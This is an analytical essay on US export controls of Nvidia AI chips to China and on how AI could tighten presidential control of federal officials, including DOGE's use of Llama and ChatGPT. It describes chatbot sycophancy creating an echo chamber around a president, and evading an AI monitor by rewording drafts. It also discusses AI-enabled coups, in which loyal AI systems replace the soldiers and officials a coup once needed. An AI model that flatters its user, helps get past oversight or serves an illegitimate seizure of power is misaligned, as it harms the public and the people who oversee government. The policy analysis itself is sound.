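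Teter gave evidence to members of Congress behind closed doors on 2 December. According to a committee summary, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, Nvidia had passed the draft conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance for comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, then asked Teter to explain the Chinese companies' views to the agencies. It is unclear whether Commerce changed anything as a result. The Atomic Energy Commission would probably not have asked the Soviet Union's purchasing agents to comment on its export conditions.

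### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 chips, or 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At the top of its range, smuggled chips would account for most of China's AI compute.

The documented cases are tiny by comparison. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the non-profit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three routes into China. Universities bought some chips through small local suppliers, traders sent others through countries such as Malaysia and Vietnam, and shell companies obscured who owned the importers. C4ADS found 56 chips worth $1.7 million on the university route between July 2025 and January 2026, and $13.4 million of chips on the Southeast Asian route over four years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation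 details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Epoch AI therefore has to infer nearly all of the 660,000 from much patchier evidence, and it is open about its uncertainty.

One prosecution shows why investigators find so little. In December 2025, an American export officer visited a Southeast Asian warehouse to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to the indictment, the company had sent at least $510 million of servers to China and showed the officer dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones. A nuclear inspector can measure the radiation from a container, but an export officer has to switch the server on or trust the label. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that only eight of these export officers worked abroad last year. The number should reach 20 by the end of 2026.

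The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that rented chips provide 24 per cent of China's AI compute this year and smuggled chips 22 per cent, according to Mint. Renting was mostly legal until November.

### Trump, Lutnick and Nvidia in November 2026

*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the administration came to restrict renting, based on interviews with six people with knowledge of the discussions. It reports that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department failed to carry it out each time.

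On 5 November Bessent pressed Lutnick in the Situation Room to act against Megaspeed. Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio were also there, and the group sided with Bessent. When Lutnick said he needed to check with the president, the others took him to the Oval Office that afternoon. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Lutnick warned of a trade war with China. Trump decided to go ahead, and outside the room Lutnick offered to "develop some options". Six days later nothing had happened. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

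Most of the sources seem to have been on Bessent's side, but officials also said that Lutnick had earlier met Trump privately to change his mind. If he succeeded, the delays in May and August were partly due to the president's own hesitation, not just disobedience. Either way, Trump's instruction had no effect until somebody wrote a rule.

A scandal at Nvidia then made waiting riskier. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is running a criminal inquiry into Megaspeed, but Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of 1 December.

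Commerce filed the new rule on 16 November. Its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Departments rarely announce that others wrote their rules, so the wording supports the account that the president's other advisers went around a reluctant secretary.

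The rule does not treat renting as an export, which avoids the legal problem that weakened Commerce's June letter about Fable 5. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips to anyone known to use them for large-scale computing on behalf of companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It applies worldwide, and officials can count a change of customer as a transfer. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions. The law firm calls some of the rule's claims about these existing arrangements "contestable". The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public could comment only afterwards.

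On 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. Hours later Commerce announced the listing of Megaspeed, a step Trump had reportedly approved in principle months before. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, said that Commerce had left out a designation that would extend the listing to foreign-made chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the gap probably matters only for weaker ones.

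Nvidia's own cut-off of Megaspeed was also incomplete. The Commerce and Justice Departments say Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). According to the summary of Teter's evidence, the decision came in October, and he may not have told Nvidia's Southeast Asian customers about it. Bloomberg found from Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 advanced Nvidia processors that November. A chipmaker that sells through other manufacturers cannot easily choose its final customers, and neither can a president who relies on the chipmaker.

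Trump did not reverse his policy on older chips. On the day Commerce filed the rule, he said that "selling the other chips is a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Four days later Bessent, who had pushed hardest for controls, told CNBC that the proper restrictions were in place. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, but considers a middle path more likely.

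### Bills to take decisions back

Several bills would move some of this discretion to Congress or limit how officials use it. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, lists the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act among them.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would do the most to change who decides on sales of advanced chips to China. Congress would have time to review proposed sales and could block them by joint resolution, as it can with arms sales. The president could veto the resolution, so opponents of a sale would usually need two-thirds of both houses. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. Even so, officials would have to disclose applications to Congress before the chips shipped, whereas Congress learned of the H200 approvals months afterwards.

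The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would give officials clear authority over chip rentals, so the president could more easily defend rules like November's in court. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to be able to locate their chips after sale. Former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia had said this was impossible without entirely new technology and that smugglers could fake a location anyway. Location checks would make chips more like plutonium under inspection, but only if someone followed up on every missing chip.

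### Chinese chips and better algorithms

China cannot yet make enough good chips to replace American ones. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, China's leading maker. It says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Memory is another bottleneck. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM3, a fast memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only about a fifth of its output is usable.

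The Institute for Progress nevertheless expects Chinese access to AI compute to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s this year to 8.8 million in 2027, of which 2.8 million would be rented, according to an October forecast reported by ServerNews. If the November rule removed every rented chip and nothing replaced them, China would still have the equivalent of 6 million H100s, about 30 percent more than this year. That would be enough for 37 of the training runs described above if one developer had all the chips, but in practice many companies share them and need most of them to serve customers.

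The shortage would hurt small developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai most, because they have no other business to fund purchases of scarce chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly hold large stocks of chips. The rule could slow several of the leading open-weight developers while leaving the biggest Chinese companies with more room to adapt. It may also encourage smuggling. Industry officials told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Mint reprinted, that small data-centre operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to move their chips to China illegally.

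Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, the run that takes 160,000 chips today would take 20,000 in two years and fall below the 750-chip threshold in a little over five. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has fallen much less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and the US government has since said that 4 kilograms is enough.

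The controls may have encouraged some of this progress. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that export limits pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, and Chan, in testimony to a House committee, also lists access to computing among the reasons for that focus. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute. Distillation partly explains why the gap is so small. Algorithmic progress steadily reduces what chip controls can prevent China from building, but it does not obviously reduce the American lead, because American developers can use efficient methods too, with far more chips.

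### Foreign buyers and American ones

A president also needs other governments, because the factories and the key machines are abroad. The State Department runs Pax Silica, an initiative to coordinate friendly countries' supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. According to Business Today, its members signed a declaration in November 2026 that commits them to stronger safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology. They will also set up working groups on weak points in supply and share information about where they need other suppliers. These commitments are weaker than those in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries accept international inspectors. Pax Silica is also partly defensive, since China dominates the supply of rare earths that American industry needs.

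The president's position is much weaker at home. Export law lets him decide whether a data centre in Malaysia may serve ByteDance, but not how many chips OpenAI may install in Texas. The November rule exempts American companies from the new licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil if exporters report the sales. Southeast Asian operators who lose their Chinese customers are already looking for American ones, and rental prices have fallen, so in the short term the rule gives American developers more compute.

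Nvidia is the exception, because it is an American company whose foreign sales depend on the president's officials. Trump reportedly assured its board that Huang had broken no national security law, and helped bring him back. No statute gives a president a say in who runs Nvidia, but its directors have good reason to listen to one who can allow or block its sales to China. He has no comparable power over the companies that buy Nvidia's chips in the United States. To ration chips among them, he would need something like the allocation power in the Defense Production Act.

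## How AI could give a president closer control of the civil service

A president has no general power to ration chips among American companies, but he doesn't need that power to use AI on the government's own staff. The federal government employs nearly three million people, and agencies can run a model on their emails, drafts and case files even if others have the same model.

No president has yet managed to supervise that many people. As Dwight Eisenhower prepared to succeed him, Harry Truman, who by then alone could order an atomic attack, predicted that the general would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. "Poor Ike", he said, "it won't be a bit like the Army". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo, uses the remark to argue that the main limits on presidents have been practical.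 Officials can delay an instruction, read it narrowly or quietly ignore it, and many don't know what the president wants.

Rozenshtein's title refers to the unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives the president full control of everyone in the executive branch. The Supreme Court has moved towards it, notably in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), when it let the president fire an agency head whom Congress had tried to protect. But a president can fire people only for conduct he knows about. Rozenshtein thinks AI could supply that knowledge with current technology or something close to it.

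### A model of what the president wants

Rozenshtein imagines a model that he nicknames TrumpGPT. He explained how it might work in a conversation with the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*:

1. Developers train the model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, giving recent ones more weight.
2. Officials have to clear their decisions with the model before they act.
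3. A White House aide shows the president a sample of the model's recent decisions, and developers use his corrections to update it.
4. In routine cases, such as benefits, asylum claims and import fees, agencies let a model score the application or decide it.

The fourth step may matter most, because Rozenshtein guesses that individual cases make up 99 per cent of the executive branch's work by volume. He says a model that scored every asylum application would be easy to build. A president could set it to reject or accept nearly everyone without having to persuade the asylum officers.

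Rozenshtein estimates that even a very diligent president has time for 20 or 30 issues. An AI model could supply a presidential "opinion" on others, such as a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food. But the president has no opinion on most such matters, so the model's answers would mostly be guesses, and much of the control would pass to the people who choose its training texts and the sample decisions the president reviews. A president who reviewed 20 decisions a week for 50 weeks would see 1,000 a year, or two or three for each of the roughly 400 federal agencies, and an aide who picked them would decide which mistakes the president saw.

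Goldsmith doubts that a model could predict even the decisions a president cares about. He cited an American attack on a suspected drug boat in September 2025, in which the commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein thinks Trump would have ordered the second strike if he had expected no bad publicity. A model that had learned from Trump's speeches might easily make the same prediction, despite Trump's denial. Rozenshtein concedes that Trump's preferences are unstable, but says AI should be compared with the officials who guess at them now. He expects AI to help least in prominent cases and most in obscure ones. That is a reasonable answer, although guesses in obscure cases are also hard to check.

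Goldsmith also asked what would happen to the things officials learn by arguing with each other. Rozenshtein replied that whether government needs such deliberation is an empirical question and that he doesn't know the answer. Part of the answer is legal, because courts can strike down a regulation if the agency gives inadequate reasons, and a model's prediction that the president would like the regulation is not an adequate reason. Froomkin (2023), in *The Death of Administrative Law*, goes further, arguing that the Constitution creates a deliberative executive branch rather than a managerial one, so Congress may use procedure to guide how officials exercise their discretion. The Supreme Court currently leans against this reading.

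### Sending information up instead

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026) that the larger gain in power would come from the opposite design, in which agencies send information up to one model that advises the president. The president would use a central hub connected to several AI agents, each drawing on its own classified or unclassified data. There might be one agent per department, or one per task, such as briefing, legal analysis or criticizing a proposed plan. Keeping the agents' data separate would make it harder for false information generated by one agent to spread to the others.

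DiNapoli's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island and did not know that nuclear-armed medium-range missiles had already arrived. DiNapoli thinks AI would have improved the intelligence and might have advised Kennedy directly. AI might have found patterns that analysts missed, but only in the information that had been collected.

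He calls such a model inevitable because company bosses and the president's own subordinates already use AI. He cites SAP research in which 44 per cent of senior executives said they would override a planned decision because of AI insights, and 38 per cent said they would trust AI to decide for them. SAP sells business software, and executives can say this in a survey without acting on it.

Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that a presidential model would be least useful in the White House, where the number of decisions is manageable, and most useful deep inside the agencies. DiNapoli thinks nearly the reverse. They disagree about whether a president mainly needs more obedience from officials or more information. One system could provide both, since a model that reads agency records to brief the president can also show which officials are ignoring him.

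The two designs differ more in their risks. A mistake in Rozenshtein's would repeat across thousands of small cases, while a mistake in DiNapoli's could affect a decision about war. DiNapoli warns that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, known as sycophancy, could create an echo chamber around the president. Few rules would stop the president from relying on the AI, because most limits on federal AI come from presidential orders and agency directives, which do not bind him. However, he must perform some duties himself. For instance, Justice Department lawyers have concluded that he cannot delegate the decision to approve a bill.

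### How much watching deters an official

Economists describe Truman's difficulty as a principal–agent problem. A principal, here the president, depends on agents whom he cannot watch all the time. An official who would rather ignore an instruction will do so if

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose an official values ignoring an order at 2 and keeping the job at 100. If being caught means dismissal, the official breaks even when the chance of detection is 2 per cent.

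| How the White House checks | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | What the official does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read 1 decision in 200 and spot every deviation | 0.5% | 0.5 | Deviates |
| AI reads every decision and spots 1 deviation in 20 | 5% | 5 | Obeys |

The AI in this example misses 19 out of 20 deviations, but it still deters the official because it reads everything.

The power to fire cannot by itself stop the official from deviating. At a 0.5 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 400, four times the cost of losing the job. The legal theory and the technology reinforce each other because the expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the expected cost of getting caught. If civil service protections cut that cost to 20, even a 5 per cent chance of detection gives an expected penalty of only 1, and the official deviates again.

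False alarms weaken the effect. Suppose the AI also flags 4 per cent of obedient decisions and the White House fires everyone it flags. The expected penalty is now 4 for obeying and 5 for deviating. That difference is less than the gain of 2 from deviating, so the official is still better off deviating. The White House would need staff to check the flags. If officials made a million decisions and deviated in 1 per cent, the AI would correctly flag 500 decisions and wrongly flag 39,600.

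Officials would also adapt. They could settle matters by phone, or use their own AI to reword a draft until the president's model approved it. They could go back to ignoring the president if this brought the chance of detection below 2 per cent.

Nobody has run such a system across the government. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, asked federal employees to list what they had done that week, and reportedly planned to sort the replies with one of Meta's Llama models. Rozenshtein's lecture presents this as a real example, but he admitted to Goldsmith that he did not know how far DOGE had got.

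The calculation also assumes that the official has little at stake. Someone who thinks an order is criminal might value refusing it at 50, since a later administration could prosecute those who carried it out, and a 5 per cent chance of dismissal would not deter them. Closer monitoring would therefore stop foot-dragging well before it stopped refusals on principle. To overcome those refusals, a president would need a way to carry out the order without the official.

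### Power without cooperation

In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the philosopher Hannah Arendt quoted a prediction that robot soldiers would replace human ones "within a very few years". She argued in the longer version, *On Violence*, that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Even a dictator who rules by torture needs secret police and informers who are willing to work for him, she wrote, and only robot soldiers could change this. Roger Berkowitz applied the argument to drones in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). He wrote that people still have to build and program the machines, but they can justify that work to themselves more easily than soldiers can justify killing dissenters.

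Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, extend the argument to a seizure of power. Someone who wants to overthrow a constitution has always needed many people to cooperate, and some refuse. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group or even one leader might manage without them. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one person, openly or in secret, or if only a few people can use the best ones.

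Using AI to tighten presidential control of the civil service would matter even if no president attempted a coup. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, observe that the public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. An AI system that officials have designed to protect secrets will not report such abuses to a journalist. It could also finish an unlawful operation before a judge had time to stop it.

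A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* objected that a leader who replaced people with AI would have to trust the AI, and could no longer easily use people to control it. The leader would still have a principal–agent problem, but with machines instead of officials. Rozenshtein answers such doubts by arguing that AI need only be more obedient than people, not perfectly obedient. But a fault in one model could affect every agency that uses it, whereas three million officials rarely make the same mistake at once.

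The leader would also depend on whoever trained the model. Anthropic writes in its published rules for Claude that an illegitimate seizure of power requires "many hands". It wants Claude to see itself as one of those hands and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that people normally respect such refusals of conscience by soldiers, doctors and pharmacists.

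If the training works, it would restore part of the check that automation removes, but it would also let a private company decide in advance what counts as illegitimate. A president could get around it by banning the company or by having an agency retrain an open-weight model never to refuse. The D.C. Circuit has already counted some of Claude's past refusals in favour of the Pentagon's ban on the company.

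O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. Goldsmith doubts that the government is competent to build a presidential model within three to five years, and Rozenshtein agrees that it could not build one on the scale of his thought experiment. Rozenshtein argues more modestly that an executive even 10 per cent more powerful would be a "massively big deal" to constitutional lawyers. Automation could also work against a president. The Washington Examiner column *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* counts 3,611 AI uses in the government's inventory as of April 2026, about half of them in operation or on trial, and argues that they are entrenching the bureaucracy.

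### Enforcing every law

Rozenshtein's other arguments are about what a president could do with a more obedient government. He expects AI to strengthen emergency powers and make military decisions harder to oversee. Two other arguments apply to ordinary domestic government.

AI could give a president closer control over enforcement. Officials cannot prosecute every violation of federal law, so they choose which ones to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to act on a violation, partly because agencies have limited resources. Rozenshtein imagines a president ordering the Department of Homeland Security to build a system that finds every visa overstay and automatically opens a case. The president could say he was only following the Constitution's instruction to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed".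 He might even claim that he had no choice, since limited resources were no longer an excuse.

Congress set its penalties on the assumption that the government would catch few offenders. If officials catch one violator in a hundred, a $1,000 fine costs violators an average of $10 per violation. Catching everyone would raise that average to $1,000, making the law far harsher even though Congress had not changed it.

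Finding a violation is easier than punishing it, however. Deporting someone still takes officers, a hearing and often a detention bed, and Congress has to pay for them. The immigration courts are already millions of cases behind. So for a long time, a president is likely to know about far more violations than he can punish, and he will still have to choose which ones to pursue. That is arguably worse than Rozenshtein's machine, which at least treats everyone alike, because a president with a complete list of violators could search it for his opponents first.

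O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether courts need to rethink the rules on selective and vindictive prosecution. A defendant who alleges selective prosecution has to show that the government spared similar people, which is very hard. A complete list of violators would be excellent evidence, if the government had to hand it over.

### Government messages

Rozenshtein's argument about messaging is weaker. The First Amendment does not restrict what the government says, and he points out that courts have never limited how much it may say. Writing a separate message for every voter used to be far too expensive, but AI makes it cheap. He describes a presidential scandal in 2027 in which a worried parent in Ohio receives invented local crime statistics while her neighbour, a law student, reads about partisan "witch hunts".

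Rozenshtein is right about the Constitution, but he leaves out a statutory limit. For decades Congress has barred agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule with covert social media messages supporting a clean water regulation. The limit is modest because the GAO cannot punish anyone. Rozenshtein's scenario also has officials persuading social media companies to bury reports of congressional hearings. Officials may ask companies to do this, but in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court confirmed that they may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech.

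The president would also face competition online. Inside an agency only his side can give orders, but anyone can publish online, and AI makes messages cheaper to produce for his opponents too. He would have an advantage mainly if he could combine his messages with data that only the government holds, such as tax or benefit records.

### The same tools in other hands

Legislators, judges and ordinary litigants can use AI against the executive. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could use it to draft bills quickly and to identify government failures from constituents' complaints. Agencies' systems might report to committees automatically or answer subpoenas without an official's cooperation. Employees might be able to report abuses without being traced. For people who deal with an agency, cheap legal help may matter more. If an agency used AI to deny 100,000 claims and a chatbot helped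 30,000 of the claimants to appeal, the agency would need people to hear those appeals, which would use up some of the time it had saved.

The executive still starts with an advantage because it has one head and far more tasks to automate, while Congress has 535 voting members who disagree with each other. Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a "capability-accountability trap" that dates back to 1887. As new technology pushes agencies to become more sophisticated, judges and legislators understand them less. The usual response has been to add procedures, which slow agencies down without bringing them under democratic control. AI could ease that problem if it gave courts and Congress expertise comparable to an agency's.

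A member of Congress or a newspaper can use a model as good as the president's, but only on the records the government releases. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, a statute has required agencies since 2022 to publish an inventory of their current and planned AI uses. An inventory entry might show that an agency uses AI to score applications, but not that the White House had changed the passing score.

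In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Legislators could then act before a system was running, while they could still demand access to its logs. Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and security clearances, but notes that any president can veto limits on his own power. Congress has a better chance of imposing such limits if it attaches them to money the president wants.

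### What the bomb could not do

In the calculation above, the bomb would be an enormous penalty with no effect on the chance of detection. A president could not credibly threaten to use it on a civil servant over a late memo, and he could not use it to decide benefit claims or write to voters. Garry Wills is right that secrecy and clearances spread through peacetime government because of the bomb, but the people who held those clearances still had to read the files and carry out the orders themselves.

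## What federal agencies have done with AI, and how courts have responded

In January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, set up an email system that is the closest any administration has come to reading replies from the whole civil service at once. OPM's new leaders arrived on 20 January and could email every federal employee four days later. On 28 January they sent the "Fork in the Road" message, which offered staff several months on the payroll if they agreed to resign. On 22 February they asked everyone for five bullet points on the past week's work, a request OPM repeated weekly until August.

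### Sorting the replies

Staff from DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, tested and used Meta's Llama 2 inside OPM to classify replies to the "Fork in the Road" message, according to beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*, which summarises a Wired article. The work was mostly clerical, since OPM chiefly needed to know who had accepted the offer. Llama 2 is an open-weight model from 2023, so DOGE did not need Meta's permission to use it. Some employees suspected that DOGE also fed the weekly reports into AI, but ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, notes that there is no evidence Llama 2 processed them.

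Auditors have confirmed less than the press reported. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025) describes scripts on one specialist's workstation that sent the emails and analysed the replies, but it does not specify whether the scripts used AI. Several officials could open the replies through a file-sharing service, and the auditors could not establish what security clearances those officials held.

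OPM wanted the weekly reports for central oversight. Its *Guidance on Government-Wide Email* (2025) suggested that agencies build the bullet points into their regular reporting to give an "enterprise-wide view" of the workforce. The White House said that more than a million people answered the first request. At a minute each, reading those answers would have taken more than 400 people a full week, so the job suited AI. But an official who was ignoring an order would be unlikely to list that among five accomplishments. Although Elon Musk, who led DOGE, had threatened to treat silence as resignation, OPM let agencies decide how to handle missing replies and let agency heads exempt anyone they chose. The programme frightened people but did not make disobedience much easier to detect.

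Reuters reported in April 2025 that DOGE was using AI to monitor federal employees' communications for hostility to Trump, including at the Environmental Protection Agency. This allegation fits Rozenshtein's theory of central control better than any other, because the theory predicts political monitoring of this kind, but the evidence for it is weak. Fortune's *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (2025) notes that Reuters relied on two unnamed people, and nothing in OPM's audit supports or refutes the allegation.

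Staff cuts gave the president more control than any of this software. By the Labor Department's count, federal employment fell by about 271,000, or roughly 9 per cent, between January and November 2025. Many of those who left took the resignation offer, which provided paid leave and did not require AI. DOGE also had a program for planning mass layoffs, AutoRIF, according to ITC.ua.

The cuts also weakened the office best placed to run a central system. OPM lost over a third of its own staff, according to a GAO analysis cited by HR Dive. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Top Management Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) covers the loss of technology staff and the difficulty of introducing AI.

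### Choosing contracts and grants to cancel

In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who spent nearly two months at DOGE, wrote an AI tool for the Department of Veterans Affairs that labelled contracts "MUNCHABLE" to mark them as suitable for cancellation. He finished a first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in the time allowed, but at half an hour each, 270 people could have done it in a month. The department could have drawn them from its more than 400,000 employees, who would have had more knowledge of hospitals than the software.

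The tool made serious mistakes. ProPublica obtained the code and the instructions to the model and asked specialists in AI and government purchasing to review them. They found that Lavingia had relied on older, general-purpose models unsuited to the task. The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, which would total more than $37 billion. Lavingia said that "mistakes were made". The specialists reviewed the code and its output but did not test the tool against contracts that specialists had already judged, so the review gives no overall error rate.

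Department officials said they had ended nearly 600 contracts after DOGE's review, under 1 per cent of the 90,000, but refused to give lawmakers details, according to ProPublica. Nobody outside the department knows how many of those the tool picked. In a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate. The deadline and the outside staff were means of central control, while the tool did ordinary triage and did it badly. GAO later examined how DOGE estimated its savings from cancelled contracts, grants and leases up to July 2026, which is a separate question from whether the right ones were cancelled.

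The evidence is much better for the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, museums and public history, because grant recipients sued. Two DOGE employees from the technology industry, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, used ChatGPT to sort the grants into spreadsheets. Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) quotes their question about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI): "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" They asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation in under 120 characters. The words "relate at all" are so broad that a history of slavery or of women's work would probably get a yes.

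According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026), the plaintiffs' case is that at least 1,400 grant recipients got essentially identical termination letters between 1 and 3 April 2025. DOGE staff acknowledged that they had not looked at any applications or supporting material. CBS News reports that Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the government had violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately.

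McMahon would presumably have reached the same result if Fox and Cavanaugh had made their list by hand. She ruled against the government because it had penalised particular viewpoints and because DOGE had no power to act. ChatGPT gave Fox and Cavanaugh, who knew little about the grants, both a list and a set of reasons. Without it, they would have had to read the applications or ask NEH staff, who might have objected. This is the clearest documented case of AI helping people sent by the White House to override an agency, though it affected only one small agency's grants.

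Using AI also created evidence, and the question officials typed into ChatGPT became part of the case against them. Two people can agree in conversation to cut anything about race without writing it down, but they have to type the instruction if they want a model to make the same cut.

### Immigration enforcement and merged records

In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give officials he designated full access to their unclassified records and to remove barriers to sharing them. Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of DOGE*, a survey of DOGE's first months, found some evidence that DOGE had helped investigate immigrants, but found it unclear whether and how agencies had carried out DOGE's AI plans. The court cases about merged records mostly concern ordinary database matching.

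In spring 2025, a team of 10 to 20 people at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database and got about 6,400 matches, an official later testified. ICE then terminated thousands of the records that students need to stay in the country, including those of people whose charges a court had dismissed. Judges around the country granted emergency relief, and the government restored the records in late April. The matching took few resources and no language model, and the errors came from treating a match as a conviction.

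ICE had more trouble getting tax data. It asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 in August 2025. Tax returns are confidential by law, and immigration officials can obtain addresses only for limited purposes, such as certain criminal investigations. In May 2025, a judge in Washington refused to block the data-sharing agreement. In November, another judge on the same court suspended the sharing after finding that the IRS had probably broken the confidentiality law in how it handed over the addresses.

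Courts have been more permissive about benefit records. In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland barred DOGE staff from most personal data at the Social Security Administration. The Supreme Court lifted that order in June while the case continued, over the dissent of its three liberal justices. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its account to the trial court and admitted that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that Social Security had not approved. In August 2025 a judge in California stopped immigration officials from using the suing states' Medicaid records, but in December he allowed them to use basic details such as addresses.

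Merging records gives a president more power over the public than over his own officials, some of whom resisted it. The acting heads of Social Security and the IRS left in early 2025 amid disputes over access to data. The administration overcame the resistance by replacing them, which presidents could do long before AI.

Immigration agencies also use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 86 of the AI uses the Department of Homeland Security listed for 2025 support law enforcement. An agency that uses AI to rank its own leads more quickly is mainly pursuing efficiency. The ranking becomes a tool of central control if the White House sets the criteria, and the published entries do not show who set them.

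### What the official inventory counts

Federal agencies were running or trialing 1,818 of the 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 inventory, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The table shows the main purposes Brookings identified at five agencies, with totals estimated from its percentages.

| Agency | Purpose | Uses for that purpose | Share of the agency's uses | Approximate total |
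|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Law enforcement | 170 | 54% | 315 |
| Homeland Security | Law enforcement | 86 | 36% | 240 |
| Veterans Affairs | Health and medical services | 166 | 45% | 370 |
| Health and Human Services | Health and medical services | 89 | 20% | 445 |
| Social Security | Services and benefits | 17 | 52% | 33 |

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105 per cent increase from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings, which seems to use a fuller 2024 list of roughly 2,130, puts the increase at 69 per cent. Even that exaggerates the trend, because NASA reported 425 uses, up about 2,260 per cent according to FedScoop, which implies about 18 the year before. Without NASA, the growth on Brookings' figures was about 50 per cent. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, also thinks some of the increase reflects better reporting.

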